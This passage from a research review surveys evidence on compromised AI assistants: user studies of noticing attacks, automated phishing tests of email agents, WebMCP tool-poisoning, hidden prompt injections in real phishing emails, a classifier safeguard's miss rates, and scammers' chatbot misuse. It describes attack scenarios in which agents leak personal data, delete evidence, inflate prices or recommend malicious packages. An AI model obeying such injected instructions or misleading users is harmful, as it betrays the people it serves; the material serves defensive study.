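|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
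| Write a medical report | Overstated a patient's depression score |
| Assess a programmer's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and invented its citations |
| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious one |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| Reply to emails | Sent personal data to an attacker, then deleted the evidence |
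| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

Participants saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside every answer. The alert interrupted participants when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

After the tasks, participants answered a survey about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in each agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

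| Warning | People | Noticed something | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer could describe the attack correctly (2.7% under the static notice and 17.2% under the alert). Li and colleagues sometimes quote the 2.7% as if it covered the whole study, but it applies only to the static notice, the weakest warning.

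### What the percentages measure

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. It matches 47 of the 549 tasks those people completed, and the other rates in the table also match counts of tasks. A higher share of people, 28% (85 of 303), noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

The group sizes are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues write that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results table has groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets total 303, and the paper does not explain the difference. The three percentages together fit only the sizes in the table. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups this uneven, so the researchers may have assigned people another way. If they introduced the stronger warnings later, for instance,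 the groups could differ in more than the warning they saw.

If the groups were otherwise alike, the reminder and the alert both outperformed the static notice by more than chance would usually produce, even after accounting for each person answering about three tasks. The difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

The experiment had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether the static notice helped. Only 24% of the people who received the notice remembered seeing it. The experiment also had no tasks with an honest agent, where some people might have reported something unusual too. The alert may have prompted some reports, since people asked about anything unusual could have remembered being interrupted.

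In some tasks there was also little to notice. The mail agent deleted both the attacker's request and its own reply. Someone comparing transport prices could not tell that one was $10 too high without finding the real price elsewhere. But an odd spelling in a cover letter was visible on the page. If few people noticed an attack, that therefore reflects how well it was hidden as well as how carefully they looked.

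Li and colleagues also conclude that people know which tasks are risky but do not act more safely. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in their sample questionnaire, the question about severity comes after an explanation of the attack. The ratings therefore show what people thought once they knew about the attack, and are little evidence of what they were aware of while working. If people answered all the questions about one task before starting the next, the explanation could also have made them more likely to report something in later tasks.

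The survey measured whether people noticed an attack. HAT-Lab's main results do not include how often people acted on one, and the expected loss from deceptive text depends on that rate. Most of its scenarios involve biased advice or leaked data, and none tests whether a person would open a phishing link or type a password into a fake form.

### Following advice despite doubts

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that did record people's actions. The researchers asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a Windows computer for working from home with the help of a security chatbot. All the participants believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was. It gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained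 to give harmful advice, such as choosing a very short password or turning off the screen lock.

Lit and colleagues report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Each person had two tasks with bad advice, so these counts imply that people followed it in 20 of 30 tasks (67%). But the researchers also report that people completed 16 of 30 tasks using the bad advice (53%), and they do not explain the difference.

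Many of these people had doubts. Of the 28 trust ratings for tasks with bad advice, the researchers classed 17 as distrust and 11 as trust. One participant who had little confidence in the firewall advice said, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". Another disliked AI in general and would not trust a chatbot with this kind of job, but still opened the firewall as it advised. If these people are typical, making users more suspicious will not be enough to protect them unless they also have another way to finish the task.

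Participants in the experiment had no internet access and had written instructions to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice. An employee at home could search the web or call a colleague, so the rate of compliance may be lower in practice. The computer was also simulated, so a bad setting could not hurt its user.

People tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, and less when its directions were wrong. One person's trust rose after the chatbot recommended disabling the screen lock, apparently because it gave accurate directions to the right menu. Accurate directions are poor evidence that the advice is safe, because an attacker's chatbot could describe Windows just as accurately. Lit and colleagues suggest displaying advice separately from step-by-step instructions and linking it to company documents that employees can check, but they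 did not test either idea.

### Whether expertise helps

In HAT-Lab, IT professionals noticed a smaller share of attacks than other people did under all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge what an agent produces but assume the agent itself is working properly. The gap was widest in the two coding tasks under the static notice, where professionals noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of attacks, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for others.

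The evidence for this is weak. Li and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison. If the three groups are combined and every task is treated as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Because each person contributed several tasks, the true uncertainty is probably greater. The coding percentages seem to rest on very few people, since 8.1% and 13.5% would match 3 and 5 people out of 37. According to an appendix, the researchers gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. The "others" in the coding tasks may therefore have included experienced programmers or health workers, so the study did not simply compare experts with beginners.

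People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But an advanced degree can be in an unrelated field, such as history, so it does not necessarily make someone an expert on software packages.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a later laboratory study, found the opposite pattern for programming skill. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the available checks did not catch. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six people were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact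 rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

No attacker was involved, but the person supervising the agent had the same problem of finding a fault in work that looked finished. Knowledge also helped some of Lit and colleagues' participants. One rejected the advice to run several antivirus programs at once because it conflicted with what they had already learned. Others accepted it because several layers of protection sounded sensible.

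People who know little about AI also seem vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a participant who rated their knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5 would have believed a chatbot's claim that they were in the top 1–2%. This is one person's reaction to a scenario, so it can only illustrate the problem.

The studies suggest that expertise in the subject of the task helps people notice faults, at least when they can inspect the faulty work. It helps much less when the evidence of a fault is missing, as with the deleted emails. Employers should not rely on expertise alone, since the advanced programmers still missed 43% of the mistakes. Confidence is an even poorer guide to whether someone will notice a problem. In HAT-Lab, people who were sure they could identify problems noticed attacks about as often as people who were not. Dissanayake and colleagues found that when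 participants missed a mistake, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

### Warnings that interrupt and are cheap to check

Li and colleagues conclude that an effective warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to verify. People absorbed in a task may never look at a warning that does not interrupt them, and those who do stop will probably guess if checking the answer would take half an hour.

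Their data only partly support interrupting users. The alert did much better than the static notice, but so did the persistent reminder, which didn't interrupt anyone. This might mean that warnings work better next to the output they concern. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of interruption, because the alert also appeared in response to suspicious output, while the reminder accompanied every answer.

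For the cost of checking, Li and colleagues compare the static notice with the alert on four tasks:

| Task | Static notice | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport prices | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

The researchers argue that the alert helped more with the first two tasks because people could check a letter or a search result quickly. This is plausible, and the differences do not come from comparing careful people with careless ones, because the same people did the cover letters and the transport prices, and another group did both the web search and the email. But each rate under the alert seems to rest on only about 20 people. The researchers also did not measure how long checking took, and they chose these four examples after seeing the results. The email result may depend less on the effort of checking than on whether people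 could check at all.

A study could test this idea by keeping the attack the same and changing only how easy it is to check. For example, half the participants might get a link to the transport company's own price, while the others would have to look for it.

The alert also had an advantage that a real one may lack, because the researchers knew where the attacks were. Even so, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks with an alert. A real alert would miss some attacks and interrupt work when there was no attack.

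Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed an attack while seeing the reminder or the alert often reported that their trust in agents had grown. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues argue that people liked the alert because they saw it as a useful safeguard, but in the alert group, those who missed the attacks rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed something (3.96). High satisfaction with a warning is therefore poor evidence that it works.

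An experiment on manipulative advice provides better evidence that warnings can help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. A random half used an ordinary chat window. The other half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, replies that used a manipulative tactic carried a small label, and clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic.

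People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment compares the warnings with no warning. The design combined one interruption with explanations that took seconds to check, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion, but the experiment did not test the two parts separately.

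The result shows what warnings can achieve when they are accurate. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and a real attacker would not supply that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The warnings also made people think much worse of the chatbot's ethics and motives, but reduced their willingness to act on its advice by less.

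### How long suspicion lasts

An obvious failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code failed a check and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for variation in task difficulty. If the result holds up, the effect of a single training exercise or alert may wear off as soon as the assistant does something right. More than 90% of the people in HAT-Lab's reminder and alert groups who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody followed up to check whether they were.

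People also need to find out when an assistant was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

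The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier trial got fewer than half right when choosing between two answers, so participants had little chance of catching errors unaided. Someone whose assistant gives false advice on a familiar subject might do better. But a compromised assistant would probably be right about nearly everything except the one thing the attacker cares about. Its record would give the user good reason to trust it, and the user might never discover the exception. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistants from the start and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

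### Links and forms

Very few experiments have tested whether people click links or fill in forms that an assistant shows them. HAT-Lab did not test this. Lit and colleagues' chatbot gave advice about settings, and the field experiments with phishing used emails that appeared to come from strangers.

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people click phishing links and give away sensitive information, but on websites rather than in an assistant's output. The researchers asked 39 people to complete tasks such as booking a flight on altered versions of real websites. One alteration added a link to a phishing page, and 15 people (38.5%) clicked it and entered sensitive information. Another added fields for details the task did not need, such as a credit score for a flight booking, and 29 people (74.4%) filled them in.

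Those rates are high, but the details belonged to an invented person, so participants risked nothing by giving them away. However, they had explicit instructions to avoid privacy violations. The links and fields were also part of a web page, where people expect forms. The study suggests that people in the middle of a task will often fill in whatever fields a form contains. It doesn't show whether they would be more or less willing to do so in an assistant's answer.

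Trust built over a longer conversation could also matter. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people spent a week chatting with two partners who followed the same romance-scam instructions, one a human and the other a language model. The participants reported more trust in the model, but they did not know it was a model until the researchers told them. The study therefore measured trust in a fake acquaintance, and people might respond differently to a request from what they know is an AI assistant.

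No one has yet run an experiment that shows people the same harmless test link in an assistant's answer and in an ordinary email, and counts the clicks. It would need a task that people cared about, an honest assistant for comparison, and some participants who were given no warning. Until then, any estimate of the harm has to assume how often users follow a compromised assistant's links and fill in its forms.

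## Automated tests of agents and reports of abuse in the wild

An agent that handles email by itself can fall for a phishing message before any person reads it. Researchers can test for this without human subjects by giving an agent an email and recording what it decides to do. These tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the attacks that testers choose. AI companies and email security firms report on attacks that criminals have used, though they usually don't know how many worked.

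### Phishing emails tuned to an agent

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested language models as inbox assistants. Each model saw one email at a time and chose an action, such as reporting the email, archiving it, clicking its link or providing information. It could also draft a reply.

The researchers counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click the link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply. No software carried out these choices, and all the companies, people and passwords were invented.

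The emails relied on persuasion. The researchers excluded fake system messages and explicit commands to override the agent's instructions, so the emails were closer to ordinary phishing than to prompt injection.

The attacking system used one language model to write emails from a set of guidelines and another to revise the guidelines based on the target agent's responses. It kept a revision only if the new emails scored higher as attacks and the guidelines still produced realistic workplace mail.

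In a first test on phishing emails from public collections, six agents detected every email and complied with none. Several of these collections date from 2005 to 2008, and the models may well have seen similar emails in training. The results changed when each agent was tested on emails tuned against it.

| Agent | Detected | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
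| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

Each rate comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails. Agents did not always obey the emails they failed to detect. GPT-5.4 missed six of 11 but complied with one. For example, an agent that replied with a harmless question would count as missing the email without complying.

Gemini complied with none of the emails tuned against it, but it complied with two of the 11 tuned against Qwen and two of the 12 tuned against Grok. Its perfect score on its own emails therefore reflects the attacker's failure to find a weakness that existed. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email, regardless of which of the six agents the attacker had tuned it against.

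Tan and colleagues then wrote one general set of guidelines, based on the kinds of persuasion that had accompanied failures. They used it to test nine more agents without further tuning. Each agent received 11 phishing emails and nine harmless ones.

| Agent | Phishing detected | Complied | Harmless emails reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 of 11 | 0 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 11 | 0 | 4 of 9 |
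| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 11 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 11 | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 of 11 | 0 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 of 11 | 7 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 of 11 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen Turbo | 0 of 11 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen Max | 0 of 11 | 10 | 0 of 9 |

Four of the nine agents detected less than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. These were mostly small or older models, but they still matter because a company may well choose a cheap model for a routine job like sorting mail. The strongest assistants, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, complied with none of the 82 phishing emails they received across all the sets of guidelines.

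The strong agents also raised false alarms. GPT-5.6 reported five of the nine harmless emails, and 20 of 58 across all the sets. The detection rate also counts archiving or ignoring an email as a detection, whatever the agent's reason. Claude Opus 4.8 took one of the four "safe" actions on all 20 emails in the batch above, including the harmless ones. Some harmless emails may have needed no reply, but an agent that archived everything would be useless and still get a perfect detection score.

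Claude Haiku 4.5's result shows another limit of the measure. The model chose a safe action for every phishing email, but was counted as complying with one because it also drafted an unsafe reply. Such a draft can do harm only if the host sends it.

The agents missed phishing emails more often when the request seemed to continue work already under way, but the correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 would be perfect). When the researchers rewrote their guidelines to rely on authority and urgency instead, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every email and complied with none. An agent that passes a test full of urgent demands can therefore still miss a phishing email whose request looks routine. People may share this weakness, since the few Braunschweig staff who answered a survey after clicking reported feeling little pressure.

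The test showed the agents each email on its own, so they could not check whether an earlier conversation mentioned in the email had taken place. A real assistant could search the mailbox, but the test can't measure how often it would do so.

### Misled agents and leaked data

Websites can mislead agents through tools as well as text. WebMCP is a new standard that lets a site offer tools directly to a visiting agent, so the agent can, for example, apply a discount code without having to find the right button.

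In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who controls a script that the site loads from another company, such as an advertising script. The attacker could replace one of the site's tools, or add a tool whose description made it sound like a necessary step. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, ranging from saving an article to updating a driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

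Attacks that replaced a tool succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the method, but the agent then completed less than 20% of its tasks. Attacks that used misleading descriptions succeeded in 36% to 61% of runs, and the agent still completed 81% to 85% of its tasks. A user would have more trouble noticing an attack of the second kind, because the report arrives or the order goes through as expected.

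Lee and colleagues then added two defences outside the model. One tied each tool to the source that had registered it and rejected any tool with the same name from another source. The other limited what information an outside company's tool could receive. With these in place, the agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

The defences greatly reduced leaks but hardly reduced calls to the malicious tool, so a test needed to count both to show that the models were still easily fooled and that the defences worked against leaks. Lee and colleagues describe being misled and leaking data as independent issues. "Separate" would be more accurate, because every call to the malicious tool in the undefended system sent data out at once. With the defences, a call no longer always leaked data, but the model's judgement did not improve, so an agent that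 believes a false tool could still give its user a wrong answer.

The 0% figure may not hold in practice. The researchers simulated the check on a tool's source in their own software. In an ordinary browser, an advertising company's script runs with the same rights as the page that loads it, so browser makers would need a reliable way to tell the two apart. The researchers also did not adapt the attacks to the defences. An attacker might, for instance, try to get private data into a field that the defence still allows.

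Newer models did better against only one kind of attack, the misleading description. With the basic version, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaked data in 74% of runs, compared with 59% for the three newer models. Tool replacement was almost as effective against the newer models, which makes sense because the agent never sees the genuine tool.

Small changes in the test also greatly changed the success rates. When the malicious tool was labeled read-only and its description contained no other persuasion, the attack succeeded in 6% of runs in one experiment and 87% in another. The second experiment used a different tool name and held the task fixed, so neither figure can be taken as the general success rate of a misleading label.

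### One email at 50% and 720 attempts at zero

Published success rates for prompt injection vary just as widely. OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine message about staff changes but was written to get ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to an outside service. In testing, it worked 50% of the time.

That rate is for one email and one user request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail and check every source that might help, which probably made it easier to lead the agent to an outside site. The researchers also reported this email because it worked. OpenAI does not give the number of trials, and if there were only ten, the true rate could be from about 24% to 76%. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

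The 720 failed attempts that Willison wanted to see confirmed are at the other extreme. Anthropic's original publication, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times and that Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. A successful attempt would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, fraud or credential phishing. The models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all ran in auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

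The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent safeguard in Codex, and 19.03% without it. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If anything, that tuning would probably make them work better on other Claude models, so it does not explain why OpenAI's model did worse. However, the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of its safeguard by the time Anthropic published.

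The result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode, because there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. Without it, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, which would match two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the safeguard more directly by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The model and the classifier are likely to fail on the same attacks, because a story plausible enough to get past one may also get past the other. Multiplying 0.09% by 7% would therefore probably understate the share of attacks that get through both layers.

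### What a run of failures can show

For 720 independent attempts with the same chance *p* of success, statisticians commonly ask which values of *p* would make a complete run of failures less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%.

This is where the earlier limit of about 0.4% comes from. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the limit, which is a little under 4% for the agents that complied with none of 82 emails in AgentPhishing.

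The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they were not independent. If every run of a scenario has the same outcome, the repeats add no information, so the effective number of attempts is 72 and the limit rises to about 4%. The right figure is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the outcome varied between runs of the same scenario.

Even a correct limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success does not stay fixed. In AgentPhishing, Qwen3.7-Plus detected every email in the public collections but none of those tuned against it. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been adapted to Opus 4.7, not to the models in the test.

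Nineteen days after Anthropic published the result, Rehberger described an attack built for the same product. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

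The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of a prepared set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that works. A company choosing between products can learn something from the average, but one with a secret that somebody would spend weeks trying to steal should care more about the best attack.

### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

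Criminals have begun to write phishing emails for AI assistants as well as people. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a campaign whose emails looked to the recipient like internal mail with a password-protected attachment. The emails also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that processed them to present them as legitimate or urgent.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation. Someone who ignored the email might still open it after the assistant recommended it. Barracuda also described an invoice email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. This is similar to the false bank details discussed above, but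 here the attacker plants an instruction instead of relying on the assistant to summarize a lie accurately.

Barracuda analysed one campaign and did not say how widespread it was. Mascellino does not mention any assistant repeating the hidden message or any victim acting on it. Arntz (2026) adds in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how each product extracts an email's content. The finding is therefore good evidence that criminals are trying this, but it does not show how often they succeed. The earlier tests of Gemini's mail summaries make success plausible, but they used different emails and an older version of the product.

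Reports of such attacks predate 2026. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. In August 2025, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described a fake password warning with hidden text that seemed to target automated security analysis.

Many emails with hidden text are meant to fool a spam filter, not to instruct an assistant, so counts of such emails don't measure attacks on assistants alone. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with added text intended to manipulate AI filters. Such text need not contain any instruction. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes scam emails found by the company Sublime Security in which the padding included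 a piece of fiction, apparently to make a fake health insurance message look like creative writing. CyberMaterial's *Scammers Bypass AI Email Filters* reports that attacks of this kind made up less than 1% of those observed.

The million emails should not be cited as attacks on assistants. When a filter fails, the message reaches the inbox, where the recipient can still distrust it, but an assistant that fails may tell the recipient that the message is safe. Barracuda's reports give examples of emails aimed at assistants but no comparable count.

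In TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint says that the formatted and plain-text versions of some recent attack emails were completely different. He says only that the invisible version "might contain a prompt injection". Mail software can detect such a mismatch whatever the sender intended.

### How scammers use chatbots

AI companies can observe a different kind of abuse, in which a scammer is the user. They ban the accounts they catch and publish selected cases.

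Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam aimed mainly at Eastern Europe. The scammers posed as hiring managers from real organisations and asked Claude to make their poor English read like a native speaker's. The field experiments with phishing emails never compared a model's emails with those of a scammer who writes badly. This case suggests that such scammers value the help, but it doesn't show that the corrected messages fooled more people.

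OpenAI and Anthropic later reported similar cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. Anthropic included a romance scam bot among its fraud cases in August 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia through both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts into ChatGPT. Other banned accounts posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

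In most of these cases, AI reduced the work needed to run an old scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods to make them more efficient and less prone to error. This fits the cost estimates from the phishing experiments, in which models helped far more by saving time than by making messages more persuasive.

Records from a banned account usually show what the user asked for but not what they sent. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) has firmer evidence than most reports. It describes accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and whose activity overlapped with that of two groups security companies were already tracking. In at least one case, a user had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they used to register for ChatGPT. Outsiders can seldom check such connections. Techzine notes, for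 example, that Anthropic found attempts to write targeted phishing emails with Claude but did not publish the prompts or technical details such as IP addresses.

Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. AI Productivity, a news site, reports that the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% over the period. The fall might mean that criminals lost interest, that they moved to models nobody monitors, or that Anthropic caught more malware writers, which would make phishing a smaller share of the total.

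OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison can include only the scammers that OpenAI recognises. It also gives the two uses equal weight, although checking a message protects one person and a single scam script can reach thousands.

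Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including scams and fraud, in cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that none of the cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except one of copying a model's abilities. This could reflect better safeguards, but scammers also have little reason to pay for a top model when a weaker one can correct their English.

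Email security companies see the messages criminals send, whichever model wrote them. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to estimate how much malicious email is AI-generated. They trained detectors on the assumption that people had written nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then used them to classify email sent up to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that about half of the spam appeared to be AI-generated, but that more targeted attacks, in which someone impersonates a colleague or supplier, used AI much less.

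The old emails are a good check on false alarms for the period they come from. If people's own writing has changed since then, or if ordinary writing software has polished it, the detectors may now count some human text as AI-generated. The share of spam that AI writes also doesn't measure how often spam succeeds, because spammers may use a model for its low cost even if their emails work no better than before.

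### Why the two kinds of evidence don't combine easily

Automated tests estimate how likely deceptive text is to mislead the model, which is only one factor in the expected loss. Another is the number of attempts. Reports of abuse should provide this number, but they mostly show only that some attempts have occurred.

Multiplying a test's rate by a number from a report would also mix different attacks. Tan and colleagues' emails came from a language model that adjusted to its target, whereas the hidden text in the campaign Barracuda reported went to whatever assistants the recipients used. Compliance varied widely between assistants given the same 11 emails, from none for GPT-5.6 to ten for Qwen Max, and Barracuda gives no breakdown of which models processed the mail.

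Reports also miss much of what criminals do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages, so any one company sees only part of an operation. A scammer who runs an open model on their own computer, as the Braunschweig researchers did, has no account that an AI company could ban.

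The publishers of these findings have different commercial interests. Barracuda sells protection against the emails it describes and benefits if customers take the threat seriously. AI companies want to show that they catch abuse and that their products add little to it, and Anthropic paid for a test in which its own models came out ahead. Findings that go against a publisher's interest therefore deserve extra weight, though the others should not be dismissed. Examples include Barracuda's conclusion that targeted attacks still made little use of AI and OpenAI's publication of an email that succeeded against ChatGPT half the time.

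A fairly simple experiment could connect automated tests with reports of real abuse. Security companies already hold real phishing emails that contain hidden instructions. They could have current assistants summarize these emails, along with harmless ones, in a closed system and count how often a summary repeats the attacker's message. This would give a success rate for attacks that criminals have actually sent, though it would not account for attackers who adapt. Mail providers with their own assistants could also search their records for summaries that passed such a message on to a user.

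## Rules on which links and images an assistant may show or open

The host controls which images load and which links appear, so it can apply rules to every web address in the model's output, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

Microsoft (2025) calls a defence deterministic if its design guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Refusing to load any image from an outside site is one example. It calls a defence probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely, as a classifier that looks for planted instructions does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get past the probabilistic ones. After fixing the image leak that Rehberger reported, it took similar steps against other ways of leaking data, including certain untrusted links.

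The rules below run roughly from strictest to loosest. The last one is hard to rank because it lets an assistant visit almost any site but strictly checks where the exact address came from.

### Showing no images or links

The strictest host shows web addresses as plain text and displays no images, so displaying an answer triggers no request. This only holds while the answer stays in that host, because many mail and chat programs turn any web address into a link. A host that sends its output elsewhere needs to control what happens there too.

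Hosts apply this rule more often to images than to links. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat on August 14, 2025, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT does not retrieve images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers, although users can still upload and generate them.

Lockdown Mode shows how much a strict setting can limit what an assistant does. Because browsing uses stored copies of pages, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI also disables agent mode and deep research, a feature that reads many web pages to write a report, and ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse. OpenAI says the setting is not for everyone and lets people with personal accounts turn it off for a single chat. This makes the setting more convenient, but someone who turns it off to finish a task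 loses its protection during that task. Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex.

### Removing outside images or waiting for a click

Google's rule for Gemini is narrower. Code called a sanitiser cleans the model's markdown before display and does not render images with external addresses. This prevents zero-click leaks through images in Gemini's answers, including the kind that EchoLeak caused in Microsoft's Copilot. Users lose photographs and charts from other websites, which matters more when they are shopping than when they are summarising mail.

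The sanitiser's image rule does nothing about one-click leaks through links.

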